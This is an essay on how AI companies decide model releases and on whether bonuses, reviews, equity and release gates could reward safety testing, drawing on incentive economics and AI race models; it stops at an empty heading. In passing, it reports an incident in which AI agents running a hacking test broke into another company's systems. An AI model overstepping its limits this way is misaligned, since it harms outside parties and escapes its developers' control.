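# Tying Pay, Performance Reviews and Release Decisions to Safety Testing at AI Companies

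## How a model release is decided and what staff are rewarded for

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earn money and build their reputations by releasing new models, the trained systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Before a release, some of their staff look for ways the model could do harm. This testing takes people, computing hardware and time, and it sometimes gives the company a reason to delay. The testers, and the managers who decide whether to delay, draw salaries, hold shares and hope for promotion, and several of those rewards grow when the company releases a model. A company could tie part of them to safety work through bonuses, performance reviews, share grants or release decisions that a named person has to sign. It is an open question whether that would change what the company releases, or when.

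Pre-release testing means the evaluations a developer runs on a model before outsiders or its wider staff may use it. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or break its rules so that the developer can fix the faults; it can continue after release. Audit readiness means having the records, access and staff in place for an outsider to check a company's safety claims without long preparation. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that nobody should accept the high-stakes outputs of AI entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Keeping that evidence in order takes work that is easy to put off, because a gap in the records rarely delays a launch the way a failed test can.

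### From trained model to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI prepared for release in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published updates while testing the model. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models add detail on steps that OpenAI described only briefly.

Before training ends, evaluation staff start testing saved versions of the model, known as snapshots, to measure what they can do in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, followed by "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, if the results leave doubt. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders.

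OpenAI acted on Astra's results immediately. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The pause did not depend on testers having a veto, because the framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the Critical level. A delay at this stage leaves hardware idle and stalls research.

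Next, the company decides whether its own staff can use the model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes something similar. After seeing early signs of strong capabilities, the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first, before staff at large could use an early version. If a reviewer says no at this stage, colleagues lose some time with a better tool, which is a small loss compared with a missed launch.

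Red teaming needs people with scarce expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists three exercises for Claude Mythos 5, whose safeguarded version for the general public is Claude Fable 5. A biological weapons exercise had five teams of three, a chemical one had ten chemists (seven with the model, three with only the internet), and a 16-hour exercise paired six biologists with experts in using language models. Expert panels inside and outside the company also probed the model. The red teamers worked with an earlier version that had its refusals removed. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare the two directly. Testing an earlier version can save weeks, but it relies on this assumption.

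Engineers then choose how to fix what the testers found. Retraining is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive, partly because a changed model has to be tested again. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it out of its rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of such attempts related to hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found in testing that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It dealt with this largely by a cheaper method, rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives in the Claude app, and left the repair in training to future releases. Engineers can delay a launch by reporting that a fix does not work, but a change to the instructions is always available as a quicker alternative.

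Outsiders also test models, though Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that five large American developers now give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release. The centre has completed more than 40 assessments. This arrangement is voluntary. So is a separate White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government had still not published the framework a month later. Under voluntary terms, outside testers can delay a launch only if the company chooses to wait for their findings.

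The staff who ran the tests write up the results. At Anthropic, the write-up goes through internal feedback and then to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgement about risk. Staff can discover problems late in the process. Anthropic admitted that, near the end of its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. A worse risk rating doesn't necessarily stop a release. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and deployed the model.

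At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and under OpenAI's framework the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Formal power to stop a launch therefore rests with top leadership and the board, and everyone below them can delay it only through what they find and how firmly they report it. A delay does the most harm at this stage, because it postpones revenue, gives rivals time and upsets the plans of every team that has worked towards the date.

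A company can also limit who gets access to a model, instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before widening access, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners while releasing Fable 5 to the public.

### What staff gain from a launch

An employee's salary hardly depends on when a model launches, but an annual bonus may if managers set yearly targets and a delay pushes the launch into the following year. Promotion depends on what reviewers can see, and a launched product is easier to see than a fault that never reached users. Status works much the same way. AI companies publish little about how they set bonuses or judge promotions, so this describes how such schemes generally work and may not fit any one company.

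Computing power is a less familiar reward. Researchers need large numbers of specialised chips for ambitious work, and *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes access to chips as a recruiting draw alongside multimillion-dollar pay. Safety tests run on the same chips. Lazzaro also recalled *Fortune*'s report that OpenAI never gave its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future and more powerful systems, the resources it had promised. A safety team without enough chips can test too little even if its staff are well paid and willing.

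Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that staff earn over several years, gives almost everyone at the company a financial interest in the launch. Its value follows the company's value, which depends heavily on what investors expect the next models to earn. A stock-market listing strengthens that interest because it can let employees sell shares they have earned, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out. Anthropic filed for a listing in 2026, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. If investors follow that advice, a delay for testing can reduce the wealth of the staff who asked for it.

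Equity can also give staff a reason to delay a release, since a disaster would lower the value of their shares. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $1 million, a month's delay lowers the company's value by 1%, and a scandal after launch would lower it by 20% (the figures are invented). The delay would cost this employee $10,000 on paper, and the scandal $200,000. Looking only at the shares, the employee should want the extra month if it cuts the chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points, which is 1% divided by 20%. This calculation leaves out any harm to outsiders that does not affect the share price. Few employees can move the share price by themselves, so equity probably has less effect on how they do any single task than on discussions about delaying a release, where everyone, including the testers, has the same financial stake.

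Public bodies treat equity in an AI company as a conflict of interest, but the company's own testers can keep their shares. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity to lead the government's testing centre, then lost the job within days amid White House concern about those ties.

### Speed with and without less testing

Some ways of launching sooner don't reduce safety. Under OpenAI's framework, staff start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding, and can reuse safeguards from earlier launches. Anthropic built its filters for Fable 5 to catch as much dangerous use as possible, and said it put off making them more precise so that it could launch sooner. As a result, users with harmless requests faced needless blocks and got answers from an older model.

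Companies can also save time by cutting the testing itself, for example by shortening a round of red teaming or not retesting a fix. One way to distinguish these savings from ones that don't reduce safety, such as an early start on safeguards, is to ask whether the person who signs off knows as much about the model, and the public is as well protected, as under the slower schedule. Automated tests are hard to classify. OpenAI adopted them because it releases models more often than it used to, and its framework pairs them with periodic deep dives that check whether the automated scores still track the real danger. If the deep dives become less frequent as launches speed up, the scores will look the same but be less reliable. A bonus for fewer days between training and launch would pay equally for an early start on safeguards and a skipped deep dive.

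### The case for releasing early

Many developers would say that more testing before release does not always make a model safer. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, AGORA's record of the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, credits iterative deployment (releasing models in stages and learning from each) with improving the company's safety infrastructure. One good argument for this approach is that a few dozen experts cannot try everything that millions of users will. OpenAI's current framework treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do in the world, and it lists staged release to wider groups, with careful monitoring, among the possible safeguards. Early access can also protect people directly. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few partners so they could use its hacking skill for defence.

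This is persuasive for faults that do limited damage and that the company can correct. It is weaker when the company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because it cannot recall them once people have copied them. The company also still has to test the model after launch, when it has already handed out the rewards for shipping. Someone has to watch the first users and act on what they find.

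The other half of the opposing view is that safety research is good for business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give three business reasons to do it: it builds a reputation that attracts talent and customers, it helps with regulation, and it sometimes improves the product. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for instance, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Morningstar calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Some investors may not value it, though. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), suggested that some could mark the stock down because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission.

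Companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to do some kinds of safety work than others. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, Delaney and colleagues counted 31 on improving human feedback and nine on safety evaluations. They found one on building small examples of deceptive models to test safety methods against, and none on risks from several AI systems interacting. They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on either topic. The count is old and leaves out unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to what the companies do today. The reasoning about incentives holds up better, because customers can reward a chatbot that behaves well in front of them but have little way to reward a test whose result they never see.

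### From a reward to a release

Tying rewards to safety is supposed to change what staff do, and thereby change how much testing happens, how good it is, and ultimately whether, when and how the company releases the model. Any of these steps can fail. Staff who earn a bonus for each completed test may pick tests they expect the model to pass. Even if better tests expose a serious fault, the chief executive may accept the risk.

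For the same reason, evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. An experiment in which a bonus makes inspectors more careful supports the link from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a careful inspector at an AI company could change a launch date. Astra is evidence about the other end of the chain, because a test result there changed the development schedule and the form of the release. But in its account, OpenAI credits its framework and the lessons of an earlier incident, in which AI agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and does not mention pay. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, and stated that its safety policy had not required it to do so.

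Rewards also influence who works at a company, which complicates comparisons between firms. Lazzaro recounted that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. If a company that pays for safety work tests more, the pay may have changed how its staff behave, or it may have attracted people who would have tested more anyway.

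## Why rewards for speed crowd out testing: the economic theory

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while wanting another. Universities, for example, hoped for good teaching but promoted professors for their research. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economics of incentives, stresses two of the causes Kerr identified, a fascination with simple numbers and too much weight on whatever managers can easily see. The survey also describes later cases. At Heinz, the food company, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, so they timed shipments to produce the increase. Sears paid car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics misled customers into buying repairs they didn't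 need.

By Kerr's reasoning, companies will tend to over-reward model launches because they are so visible. But bad rewards don't always make people hasty. Kerr's doctors leaned towards treatment because they risked a lawsuit if they sent a sick patient home but rarely got into trouble for treating a healthy one. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that what Kerr called folly can be sensible, because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. An AI company might pay for launches and rely on its engineers' professional pride to ensure that testing gets done. Whether that works depends on how much the pay draws effort away from testing, which anecdotes like Kerr's can't establish.

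### How a launch bonus moves effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, put the problem into mathematics. Economists call it the multitask problem: people whose pay depends on one measurable task tend to neglect others that are harder to measure. Take an engineer who divides the week between launch work and testing, and whose pay is

w = s + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here s is a fixed salary, x₁ is a measure of launch work, x₂ is a measure of testing, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates. Each measure equals the hours spent on the task plus luck. Working also tires the engineer and takes up free time, and this burden depends only on the total hours spent on both tasks.

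If the engineer moves one hour from testing to launch work, total hours stay the same, so the change takes no extra effort, and pay changes on average by b₁ − b₂. If launch work pays even a dollar more per hour, the engineer gains by moving that hour, and then the next, until no testing remains. If the two rates are equal, the engineer has no reason to prefer either task and can follow the manager's instructions. That also holds when both rates are zero. The engineer still does some work then, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their jobs up to a point and need a bonus only to go beyond it.

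The figures in this example are invented. The engineer happily works 40 hours a week. Each hour beyond that is more unpleasant than the last, and the engineer would want $100 to work the 60th. An hour of launch work is worth $100 to the company. Each of the first ten hours of testing is worth $400, because it catches faults that would be expensive later, and further testing adds nothing. The last column of the table shows the value of the work minus the unpleasantness of the extra hours, measured in dollars. It leaves out the cost of exposing the engineer to luck. It also leaves out pay, because pay only moves money from the company to the engineer.

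| Hourly bonus: launch / testing | Hours: launch / testing | Value of the work | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 / $0 | 30 / 10 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| $100 / $0 | 60 / 0 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 / $90 | 60 / 0 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| $90 / $100 | 0 / 60 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| $100 / $100 | 50 / 10 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Equal bonuses give the best result, but the company can pay them only if it can measure testing as well as it measures launch work. If it can't measure testing at all, b₂ has to be zero, and any launch bonus ends all testing. The best launch bonus is then $100 an hour, which yields $5,000, while a plain salary yields $7,000, so the company should pay no launch bonus. But if each of the ten hours of testing were worth less than $200 instead of $400, the launch bonus would yield more than the salary, even with no testing.

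Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless unless someone also does the unmeasured task. The best bonus on the measured task is then zero, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail, and a builder who hurries to earn a bonus will skimp on it. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a rival explanation, that homeowners change their plans too often for a deadline clause to hold.

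Most jobs are less all-or-nothing than this. An engineer who takes on more launch work may cut testing a little without dropping it. For that situation, with testing still unmeasured, the best launch bonus in the model is

b₁ = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of one more hour of launch work, B₂ is the value of one more hour of testing, and k is the number of hours of testing that the engineer drops for each extra hour of launch work. R grows with the role of luck in the launch measure and with the engineer's dislike of risk. Suppose R is zero, B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $150. If launch work displaced no testing, the best bonus would be $100. If each extra hour of launch work displaces half an hour of testing, the best bonus falls to $25. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the best bonus is −$20, which means the company would do best to charge engineers for launch work.

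Much of the disagreement about launch bonuses is about k, which can be negative. An engineer who builds good automatic tests may find it easier to launch, because faults turn up early and are easier to fix. With k at −0.2, the best launch bonus in this example rises to $130, and paying for speed also increases testing. A negative k is plausible for tests that catch crashes or wrong answers, which customers would complain about anyway. It is less plausible for a search for rare dangerous abilities, which uses scarce chips and experts and may turn up a reason not to launch. The model doesn't supply a value for k, so experiments or company data are needed to show which case applies.

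### Rewards that remain without a bonus

Engineers can have a financial reason to launch even without a launch bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers have reasons to teach to the test even if nobody pays them for scores, because good scores make them look talented and can lead to a higher salary later. Launches can likewise improve an engineer's reputation. In the example above, if a visible launch record adds the equivalent of $50 an hour to future earnings, abolishing the bonus still leaves a gap of $50, and engineers still do no testing. To close the gap, the company would have to find a usable measure of testing or make launches count for less in promotions.

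A fixed promotion rule is one way to weaken career rewards. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that a company can sometimes gain by promoting only on verifiable results, even though it will occasionally promote the less able person, because staff then stop doing things of little use to impress managers. This helps only if the company chooses the right results, and promoting people for the number of models they ship would make matters worse.

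Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees with contractors who own the assets they work with. A strong bonus for output is less dangerous when the worker is an owner, because owners bear any loss in the asset's value and so have a reason to look after it. Employees who don't own the asset will neglect it if the bonus is strong. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Staff who hold shares in an AI company are also owners, but on a far smaller scale than a franchisee, so their shares do little to protect testing from a strong launch bonus.

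Another remedy in the model is to give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a company should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into another, even when the two employees are equally able. It can then pay a strong bonus in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. Applied to an AI company, this suggests paying launch engineers partly for launches and testers almost entirely by salary. Splitting the jobs works less well where care is part of the launch work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker on piece rates can always trade quality for speed. An engineer who trains a model can do the same while documenting it or fixing a fault. The split also doesn't help with the executive who decides on the release, because that person has to weigh both tasks.

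The theory fits some facts about ordinary workplaces. Electronics companies tended to use employees rather than independent agents as their sales force where they found individual sales hard to measure. Prendergast (1999), a survey of incentives in firms, predicts more generally that complex jobs will usually lack explicit performance pay. This evidence about how companies choose to pay people supports the idea that managers worry about neglected tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how much neglect a bonus causes, and none of it comes from AI companies.

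### Measures that reward the wrong work

The obvious response is to pay for testing too, which requires a suitable measure of it. The economist George Baker showed in 1992 that a company should weaken a bonus when staff can raise the measure without producing what the company wants. His 2002 paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their distortion, which is how far they depart from the true goal, and their risk, which is how much luck affects them.

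Gibbons gives a simple version that is easy to try out. An employee can put effort into two activities. The numbers f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each activity adds to the company's true goal, and g₁ and g₂ are what it adds to the measure. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose the company pays testers for each test they complete. They can run hard tests that might expose a serious fault, or easy tests that the model is sure to pass. Each unit of effort on hard tests adds 1 to safety and effort on easy tests adds nothing, so f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. If the company counted only hard tests, g₁ would be 1, g₂ would be 0, and the best bonus rate would be 1. If it counts both kinds and they take equal effort, g₁ and g₂ are both 1 and the best rate falls to 1/2. If testers can finish easy tests twice as fast, g₂ is 2 and the best rate falls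 to 1/5. Even at the best rate, the company gets only half the benefit of a perfect measure when the tests take equal effort, and a fifth when easy tests are twice as fast.

Baker expressed this as the angle between two arrows. The arrow (f₁, f₂) points towards the goal, and the arrow (g₁, g₂) points towards a higher score. A bonus is fully useful when the arrows line up. In the two bad cases above, they are 45 and 63 degrees apart. For arrows of fixed length, the best bonus rate shrinks with the cosine of the angle and reaches zero when the arrows are at right angles. Gibbons's version assumes that one activity doesn't make the other more tiring, so it leaves out the competition for hours that drives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. A company can have both a misaligned score and competition for hours.

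A measure can track the goal well and still be a bad basis for pay, because people may act differently once their pay depends on it. Gibbons uses the example of a division's earnings and the company's share price, which rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. Paying managers for earnings would still lead them to neglect long-term work. Baker used this reasoning to explain why a school system may test its pupils but not pay teachers by the scores. Similarly, an AI company may learn more from a safety score if nobody's bonus depends on it.

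Paying more for safety can therefore backfire. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a paper on managers' contracts, makes the general point that the best contracts put less weight on what they measure badly. This draws too much effort to what they measure well, but raising the weight on the bad measure only increases gaming. The paper suggests the choice of manager as a partial remedy. For an AI company, that would mean appointing people who care about testing for its own sake, which is harder to specify in a contract than a bonus percentage.

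### Why safety is a hard case

Serious accidents are rare, so results are weak evidence of effort. Suppose that careless teams cause a serious accident in one launch out of 50 and careful teams in one out of 100. After ten launches, the careful team has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless team has an 82% chance. A bonus of $50,000 for every launch without an accident would pay a careful employee only $500 more per launch, on average, than a careless one. Larger bonuses would strengthen the incentive, but they would also make each person's income depend more on luck. Kaarbøe and Olsen's version of Baker's formula accounts for this drawback, so the best bonus rate in it falls as luck plays a bigger part.

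Harm also arrives late, sometimes after the company has paid the bonus and the employee has moved on. Deferral, or paying part of a bonus months or years later, helps with the delay but doesn't solve the problem that accidents are rare. Rewarding the testing itself avoids the wait, but a thorough test that finds no fault looks the same as a superficial test that missed one.

Much of the damage also falls on people outside the company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is unsafe, though Askell and her coauthors doubt that buyers of AI can judge this well. Pedestrians have no such choice, and companies tend to spend too little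 on protecting people whose losses they don't have to cover.

The law can make companies pay for such losses, but only up to what they own. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this limit, known as being judgment-proof, among several reasons leading AI companies may take too little care. For example, a test that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 million to society. A company that could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt would save just $20 million in expected payouts by running the test, so it would rationally skip it if it cost $30 million. Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that rivals share the benefits, which further weakens the incentive.

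These problems concern the company's own goals, and no employee bonus scheme can correct them. Holmstrom and Milgrom measure the value of work by what it is worth to the employer. If the employer values a test at $20 million when it is worth $100 million to everyone, a perfect scheme will produce the amount of testing that suits the employer.

### When rivals are racing

Competition can reduce how much testing is in an employer's interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes how much teams mind losing, called enmity. At 0, a team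 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

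Extra teams can raise the danger, partly because the leader's margin tends to shrink as more teams enter. Information can raise it too, because teams that know how close their rivals are can cut safety by exactly the amount needed to win. Pay could affect enmity in this model. If a rival's success would wipe out much of the value of employees' shares, employees have a stronger reason to see that success as a disaster, whatever their views on safety.

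*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives competition a larger role. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

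The study also identifies a critical number of firms. Once there are more than that, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they keep racing. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For instance, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 by winning the race (these numbers are invented). If it stays out, there is a 40% chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 40. If it joins, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 42%, but the firm has a 10% chance of winning, which brings its expected loss down to 37, so it joins even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

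Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but more likely when the number is above it. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers.

Both models assume much of what they conclude. They assume a single race with a very large prize for finishing first, and that safety takes resources from speed. Askell and colleagues also rely on a first-mover advantage, but they concede that it may be weak, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also suggest that AI development may be a race without a finish, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. The frequent releases of competing AI models look more like this kind of race. A company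 in an endless race can recover from a month's delay, but it also repeatedly faces the temptation to cut testing.

### What one company can do alone

In the earlier example, the company wanted ten hours of testing because each was worth $400, compared with $100 for an hour of launch work. If a rival is about to take its customers, an hour of launch work might be worth $450. The company would then want no testing, and more effective incentives would make staff more likely to do none. Internal incentives can stop staff from testing less than their leaders want, but they do little when a rival makes the leaders themselves want less testing.

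Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors then slow down too. A bonus plan could form part of such a commitment if outsiders could see it and the company couldn't quietly change it. Rivals have no reason to slow down in response to a private plan that the board can rewrite next year. A promise to test must also be credible, so audit readiness has some strategic value, because rivals are more likely to believe a company that can prove what it tested.

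Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation at the time, offer a broader reply to the pessimism of the race models. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure, so no company can gain much by going below a certain standard. In the example, these pressures would raise the value of an hour of testing at every company at once. Leaders would then want the testing, and would need internal incentives only to make sure that their staff do it.

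Where outside pressure is weak, Askell and colleagues see the problem as one of cooperation. Companies are more likely to keep to a safe standard if they trust one another, if they would all gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if cooperation failed, and if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. These conditions can change. For example, shared safety research and more openness to oversight would build trust. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can become self-fulfilling, although they make that assumption themselves to study a bad case.

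How hard cooperation is depends on what a company would do if it expected its rivals to be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes that this describes AI, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Askell and colleagues also use a looser definition, in which each company cheats because of what it expects the others to do. A company that cheats only out of fear may need only good evidence that its rivals are testing properly, while one that would cheat regardless needs a penalty.

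### Joint pacing and competition law

Calls in 2026 for AI developers to slow down together rest on the reasoning that if every company delays by a month, none loses its place and each has another month for testing. The objection comes from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making certain agreements at their customers' expense. Companies that agree to release their models later would be holding back products that customers want, and they could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

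Askell and colleagues distinguish harmful competition from useful competition by who benefits. A price war is bad for the companies but good for their customers, so the law is right to stop companies from agreeing to end it. Competition harms the public when it leads factories to pollute more, and they put a race to cut safety in the same category. They add that companies can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete in research. This economic argument, which a court might not accept as a defence, makes an agreement on minimum tests easier to justify than one on release dates. An agreement on tests restricts only the harmful part of competition, though it would still delay some launches.

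A government rule would spare companies from having to make an agreement among themselves. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some heads of AI companies may call for regulation while investing billions in the technology because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The study's other remedies include fewer competitors and a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down. Reducing the number of competitors conflicts with competition policy even more directly than joint pacing does, and it would give the remaining companies more power over prices and the technology.

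## Ways to put safety work into reviews, bonuses and equity

The simplest way for leaders to get staff to spend time testing a model properly is to make safety a fixed share of the annual bonus and have someone score it at the end of the year. This is called a weighted metric, and it lets good results elsewhere make up for a bad safety score.

Listed companies offer few examples to copy. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, the documents in which listed US companies explain executive pay. Only 58 companies, about 2%, tied executive incentives to AI in any form, and most of those rewarded adopting AI and building skills in it. One industrial company tied roughly 5% of its annual bonus to how widely it used AI. Haggerty warns that such a metric can reward managers for rolling out tools that get little use. A safety metric could likewise reward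 managers for running tests whose results nobody acts on.

### A manager with a $100,000 bonus

Suppose a manager can earn a bonus of $80,000 for launching on time and another $20,000 for safety (the figures are invented). Shortly before the launch, red teamers find a serious fault. Fixing it would delay the launch and cost the manager $40,000 of the launch bonus. Ignoring it would cost at most the $20,000 safety bonus, so the manager is at least $20,000 better off launching with the fault. In practice the gap is probably wider, because the safety bonus covers a year's work. If one unfixed fault reduces it by a quarter, ignoring the fault costs only $5,000.

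Raising the safety share of the bonus helps, but the share has to be very large if ignoring a fault costs the manager only a small part of the safety money. Suppose a delay costs the manager half of the launch money. If ignoring the fault costs all of the safety money, the manager loses the same amount either way when safety makes up a third of the bonus. If ignoring it costs only a quarter of the safety money, the safety share has to reach two thirds, and few companies would base most of a launch manager's bonus on safety.

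A boss with the same launch target as the manager has little reason to mark the manager down, and Haggerty notes that scoring by judgement relies more on management's opinion. Six large AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have an internal team that checks its safety controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. Any of these three could score safety for the bonus plan instead. The external auditor would gain least from a launch, although it would usually depend on the company for its fee.

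### Paying later

A company can defer part of a bonus and later cut the unpaid part (malus), or demand back money it has already paid (clawback). Malus is easier to enforce because the company still has the money. The reasoning comes from banking, where a loan can look profitable for years before it fails. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, calls in *Compensation Practices* for pay that reflects every type of risk, rises and falls with results, and takes account of how long risks last.

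Suppose the company in the example defers half of the manager's $100,000 bonus and cancels that half after a serious incident. If rushing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an incident, the manager's expected loss is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. That reduces the advantage of launching with the fault only from $20,000 to $17,500. To eliminate the advantage, the company would have to put $400,000 at risk, four times the annual bonus.

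An AI company could reach that sum through equity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of the target pay of Anthropic's executives is equity that they earn over several years. Their 2026 awards also carried a performance condition concerning the company's stock-market listing. A company could add a safety condition to such awards. A manager who dislikes risk would give a possible $400,000 loss more weight than its expected value. One who expects to leave soon, and to lose the unearned shares anyway, would care less about that loss.

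The speed of AI development makes deferring bonuses awkward. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". If a company releases a model every eight weeks, a three-year deferral covers about 19 releases. When harm is discovered, the company has to work out which release caused it and whose bonus to cut. If it cuts everyone's, each manager has little reason to be careful.

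Misconduct, such as hiding a finding or recording a test that nobody ran, may be a better trigger because it doesn't depend on whether an accident happens. If an audit would catch the manager 40% of the time, the expected loss on the same $50,000 is $20,000, enough to cancel the gain from launching with the fault. The company would need a rule that staff must report and fix serious faults, and records good enough for an auditor to spot a breach.

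### Release gates

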